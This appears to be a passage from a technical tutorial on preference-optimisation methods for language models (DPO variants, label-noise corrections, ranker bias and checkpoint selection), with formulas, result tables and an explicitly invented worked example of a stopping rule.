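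The new formula has much less effect on answers that lose probability, because $t + \log t$ is almost the same as $\log t$ when $t$ is close to zero. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers can therefore still fall together. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that chi-squared penalties can make training numerically unstable.

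PRO, the method of Guo and colleagues, accounts for the answers that DPO ignores by treating every answer outside the labelled data as part of one combined answer. The probability of this combined answer is whatever the labelled answers leave over. For preference pairs, PRO adds comparisons between labelled answers and the combined one to DPO, and counts them all as ties. In the earlier three-answer example, a policy that gave the unseen answer 99% of the time had the same DPO loss as the unchanged policy. But at $\beta = 1$, a tie between a labelled answer and the unseen one has a loss of 2.65 under that policy and 0.69 under the unchanged one.

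Guo and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked the length of its answers and their win rate, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Under DPO, the answers grew much longer and the win rate fell substantially. Under PRO, both stayed close to their values at the first measurement. PRO's flat curves could mean only that it had stopped learning, so comparing the methods at their best $\beta$ is more informative. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored as follows.

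| Test | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 19.2% | 29.0% |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.8% | 61.3% |

For answers of realistic length, PRO's restraint is weaker than it appears in the toy example. Each labelled answer has a tiny probability, so the combined answer has nearly all the probability both before and after training. A tie with the combined answer then mostly keeps a labelled answer near its original probability, and probability can still move freely among the unlabelled answers. Guo and colleagues accept this loss of detail to reduce the computation needed.

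PRO also needs a second setting, $\alpha$, for the strength of the restraint. One test used the version that trains on single answers marked good or bad, with 99% of the good answers removed. The win rate fell to 5.6%, and the model repeated meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and then a hundredfold didn't fix this, but raising $\alpha$ brought the win rate to 57.2%. A larger $\beta$ evidently can't replace a restraint that covers more answers.

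AuxDPO tackles the limited set of rewards that a policy can express. Gopalan and colleagues give each of the $n$ pairs two adjustable numbers, $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$, to absorb what the policy can't represent:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum\log\sigma(\beta\rho + \delta_w - \delta_l) + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{1}{2n}\sum\big(\delta_w\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \delta_l\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\right\rVert^2$$

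Without the penalty, these numbers could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty keeps them from fitting any pattern that the policy could learn with a small change to its parameters.

In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the policy's single parameter $t$ moves answers 1 and 2 in opposite directions, and the penalty forces $\delta$ to be equal for those two. With $\delta$ set to zero for answer 3, the comparisons with that answer require $\beta t + \delta = 1$ and $-\beta t + \delta = 2$. At $\beta = 2$ the solution is $t = -0.25$, which gives a mean reward of 2.09. Plain DPO's mean reward fell to 1.88 when most of the data compared answers 1 and 3, but AuxDPO still reaches 2.09 in that case, as long as the data include some comparisons with answer 2.

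Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference is large, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show whether the model over-optimises when it writes open-ended answers. AuxDPO also needs the reference model's gradients for the labelled answers, which adds computation, and its theory assumes correct labels and a large $\beta$.

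### Correcting for wrong labels

If random mistakes flip a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, a small change to the loss cancels their average effect. Write $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the DPO loss when the recorded winner leads by $z$. The aim is a new loss $\tilde\ell$ that equals the clean loss on average:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-z) = \ell(z)$$

The same equation has to hold with $-z$ in place of $z$. Solving the two together gives

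$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, rDPO, a robust version of DPO, multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. With 40% flipped, the multipliers are 3 and 2. Larger multipliers magnify chance variation, so matching the precision of clean labels takes roughly 3 times as much data at 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

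The correction works only for mistakes unrelated to the content of the answers. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels favours an answer, the new loss treats the true share as $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, the true gap is 0.85, and 28% of the labels are wrong.

| Which labels flip | Recorded share for the shorter answer | Gap under DPO | Gap after correction |
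|---|---|---|---|
| 28% of all labels, at random | 59% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 40% of those that favour the shorter answer | 42% | −0.32 | −0.76 |

The correction removes random error exactly, but its formula increases every departure from 50%, whatever the cause. With the length bias, the policy already preferred the wrong answer, and the correction more than doubles the strength of that preference.

Qu and colleagues model the label noise with two flip rates, one for each direction, and let both vary from pair to pair. If 40% of the labels favouring shorter answers flip and no others do, a true share of 70% for shorter answers appears as 42%. A trainer who knew the flip rates could divide 42% by 60% to recover the true share. To find those rates, the trainer has to have people relabel a sample, then sort the mistakes by length, and sort the sample again for every other suspected bias.

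A further weakness of rDPO shows up when each pair has a single label, as most do. The pressure to widen the gap fades under DPO. Under rDPO it never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is a third at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the problem with unanimous labels gets worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, avoid this by putting the flips inside the logarithm. The recorded label has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z) + \varepsilon\sigma(-z)$. Minus the log of that, apart from a constant, is their UDPO loss:

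$$-\log\frac{e^z + a}{e^z + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The loss pushes the policy less when it strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label, so a few bad labels can't dominate training. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but they assume that people are unanimous about every pair. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the assumed flip rate is 40%, the loss can fit a recorded split of at most 60 to 40. Training then pushes for an infinite gap between the two answers, as it would if everyone preferred the same one.

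They tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training.

| Method | Dialogues, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Summaries, no added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
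| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped at random, both corrections beat DPO by a wide margin. On summaries without added flips, IPO improved on DPO as much as the corrections did. IPO has no setting for noise, so part of the corrections' advantage there may come from something other than correcting for noise.

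Qu and colleagues try to find the bad labels instead of assuming a rate. A small network learns a weight for each pair, and the weights are judged by whether the policy's preferences stay the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated the two groups. This test would not detect a ranker's bias towards long answers at any noise rate, because rewording the prompt doesn't change which answer is longer.

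### Using the size of the gap

Ordinary preference pairs discard the ranker's scores. In the driving-test example, the warmest answer beat the coldest by 4.7 on the log-odds scale and the runner-up by only 1.3, but DPO would treat both as wins of the same kind. Viano and colleagues put the rating gap $\Delta$ back into the loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\rho - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho) + \frac{(\Delta-\beta\rho)^2}{2V}$$

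A smaller $\beta_1$ or $V$ means more trust in the ratings. RDPO requires a wider gap for pairs with a larger rating difference, but its loss has no finite target. ML-RDPO has a finite target even when a pair has only one label. For the pair with a rating difference of 1.3, the target is 1.5 at $V = 1$ and almost exactly 1.3 at the paper's value of $V = 0.01$.

RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons with other methods, across three models and two benchmarks. Viano and colleagues also swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. Performance dropped quickly when trust in the ratings was set high, but hardly changed when it was set lower. Lower trust also reduces the benefit of accurate ratings, and a trainer needs some outside check to know whether the ratings are accurate.

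When a trait classifier only ranks outputs, the size of a rating error doesn't enter the loss, which limits the harm from huge errors. Using the rating gap $\Delta$ in the loss removes this protection. Capping $\Delta$ would restore some of it, but wouldn't remove a consistent bias towards longer outputs, which affects both the ratings and the rankings.

### A better ranker

Averaging several classifiers reduces the errors they don't share. If quality and a single classifier's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the classifier misorders 25% of random pairs. Averaging ten classifiers with independent errors lowers this to 10%. If half of the error variance is common to all ten, the average misorders 20%, and adding more classifiers barely helps. Classifiers trained on the same labels probably share much of their error, as the ten toxicity probes may have done.

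Another option is to use several rankers and give each answer the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, review such ensembles and conclude that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members can be wrong in the same way about unfamiliar text. In their own reinforcement-learning runs, a reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers used only word choices that its training data supported, and on 58.1% when they didn't. Answers with unsupported word choices became more common during training.

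One remedy penalises unsupported word choices during reinforcement learning. A DPO trainer could adapt the idea by discarding answers unfamiliar to the classifier before ranking the rest, but this would also discard any good answers among them.

Requiring two rankers to agree helps most if they are of different kinds, such as a small classifier and a prompted language model. If each misorders 25% of pairs independently, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 10% of those are wrong. If their mistakes overlap so that both are wrong on 15% of pairs, they agree on 80%, and 19% of those are wrong. High agreement can therefore be a sign that the rankers share mistakes. Requiring agreement also discards data and tends to keep the easy pairs.

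One way to remove length from the score is to fit a line to the classifier's scores as a function of length and rank answers by what is left over, but this can overcorrect. In the earlier example, where the classifier adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, the method works perfectly if length and quality are unrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, a perfect ranker with five samples would choose answers 1.2 standard deviations longer than the rejected ones, and the biased classifier chooses answers 1.8 longer. The correction reduces this difference to zero, so it goes from 0.6 too large to 1.2 too small.

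The better approach is to fit the line to the classifier's errors. People rate a sample of answers, the trainer subtracts their ratings from the classifier's scores, and the slope of the difference against length is the bias to remove. With 500 ratings and a noise of one standard deviation, the slope has a standard error of about 0.045, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.5. The trainer can use the same sample to test for bias related to exclamation marks or stock phrases, but not to find a bias that nobody thought to measure. Correcting for length alone may also leave the decline in place, as the length penalty that Rafailov and colleagues tried in DPO suggests.

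Retraining the classifier on the current model's samples can catch unforeseen mistakes, provided the new labels come from people or a trusted judge. When Wolf and colleagues did this with a gold model's labels, over-optimisation became milder in each round. Which answers are labelled matters as much as how many. In the rare-trait example, 200 random answers would contain about 10 false alarms, while 200 answers flagged by the classifier would contain about 100, which would otherwise have become chosen answers. The retraining data still needs some random answers, or the classifier will misjudge how common the trait is.

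### Less training

Raising $\beta$, stopping earlier and drawing fewer samples per prompt all limit the trait as well as the errors. How much of the trait is lost depends on where the peak lies. The table adds the classifier's score to the earlier example where extra length eventually does harm.

| $\beta$ | Gain in usefulness | Gain in the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
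| 0.25 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 10 |

Doubling the best $\beta$ loses a quarter of the gain, and halving it loses all of the gain. When the peak is uncertain, training too little therefore loses less than training too much, at least for a curve of this shape.

Liu and colleagues point out that, for any one pair, $\beta$ changes only the size of the gradient, not its direction, so the update still raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Adding a likelihood term does change the direction.

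Drawing fewer samples per prompt weakens the selection of every feature in the score. Going below about five seems to sacrifice much of the improvement, since the Llama model of Xiao and colleagues gained 13 points between two samples and five and at most 2 beyond that. Stopping early requires no extra training, but somebody has to recognise when to stop. Pang and colleagues chose their checkpoint by accuracy on 1,000 problems held out of training, which works because mathematics has known answers. Choosing a checkpoint for warmth depends on a judge, because there are no known answers to check against.

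### Judging the result

The classifier that made the pairs can't fill that role. In the table above, its score doubles as $\beta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while usefulness falls from 2 to 0. Fresh prompts don't help, because the classifier gives longer outputs higher scores on those too.

A second judge should differ from the ranker in both its labels and its type of model, and should play no part in ranking or filtering. Using it to pick a checkpoint is also a mild form of optimisation. If six equally good checkpoints were each tested on 500 prompts, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true rate by nearly 3 points on average. People should therefore compare the selected checkpoint with the starting model on new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some of their time is best spent on answers where the ranker and the second judge disagree.

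During training, it is worth logging:

- the KL divergence from the original model, including when the reference changes between rounds
- average length, and the words and phrases whose frequency has grown most
- the ranker's score and the second judge's win rate, side by side
- scores on unrelated prompts, such as code and translation, with and without the system prompt used in training

A trainer can use the KL divergence to compare runs and notice sudden changes, but it doesn't measure whether a change is good. The trainer needs the other measurements to explain what caused a change.

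### A stopping rule

The following numbers are invented. A trainer who wants a warmer chatbot saves a checkpoint after every 2,000 pairs. A second judge compares each checkpoint with the starting model on 500 prompts and picks the answer that would serve the user better, with warmth as one consideration. The trainer also tracks the phrase "I'm so sorry". The last column shows accuracy on unrelated tasks.

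| Pairs | Classifier score | KL divergence | Judge's win rate | Average words | Answers with the phrase | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 50% | 110 | 2% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.58 | 3 | 56% | 114 | 3% | 81% |
| 4,000 | 0.69 | 7 | 61% | 119 | 4% | 81% |
| 6,000 | 0.77 | 12 | 62% | 128 | 8% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 20 | 60% | 149 | 17% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 33 | 55% | 171 | 31% | 76% |

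Before training, the trainer sets three limits: average length may grow by at most 20% (to 132 words), the phrase may appear in at most 10% of answers, and accuracy on unrelated tasks may fall by at most 2 points. Training stops once two checkpoints in a row break a limit. The trainer then finds the highest win rate among the checkpoints within the limits and picks the earliest of those checkpoints whose win rate is within one standard error (about 2 points here) of the highest.

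Training stops at 10,000 pairs because the outputs from that checkpoint and the one before it are too long and overuse the phrase. Among the checkpoints within the limits, the one at 6,000 pairs has the highest win rate, at 62%. The rule selects the checkpoint at 4,000 pairs because its win rate is only one point lower. Selection by the classifier's score alone would have chosen the last checkpoint, which is the worst since the start of training.

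Following the rule may lower real quality by a point in exchange for a smaller change to the model. The limits are matters of judgement, and a trainer who sets them after seeing the results can justify almost any checkpoint. As a final check, people compare outputs on 200 new prompts, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A win rate near 61% would support the second judge's scores. An even split would mean that the judge probably shares some of the classifier's biases, and using its scores to choose a different checkpoint wouldn't solve that.
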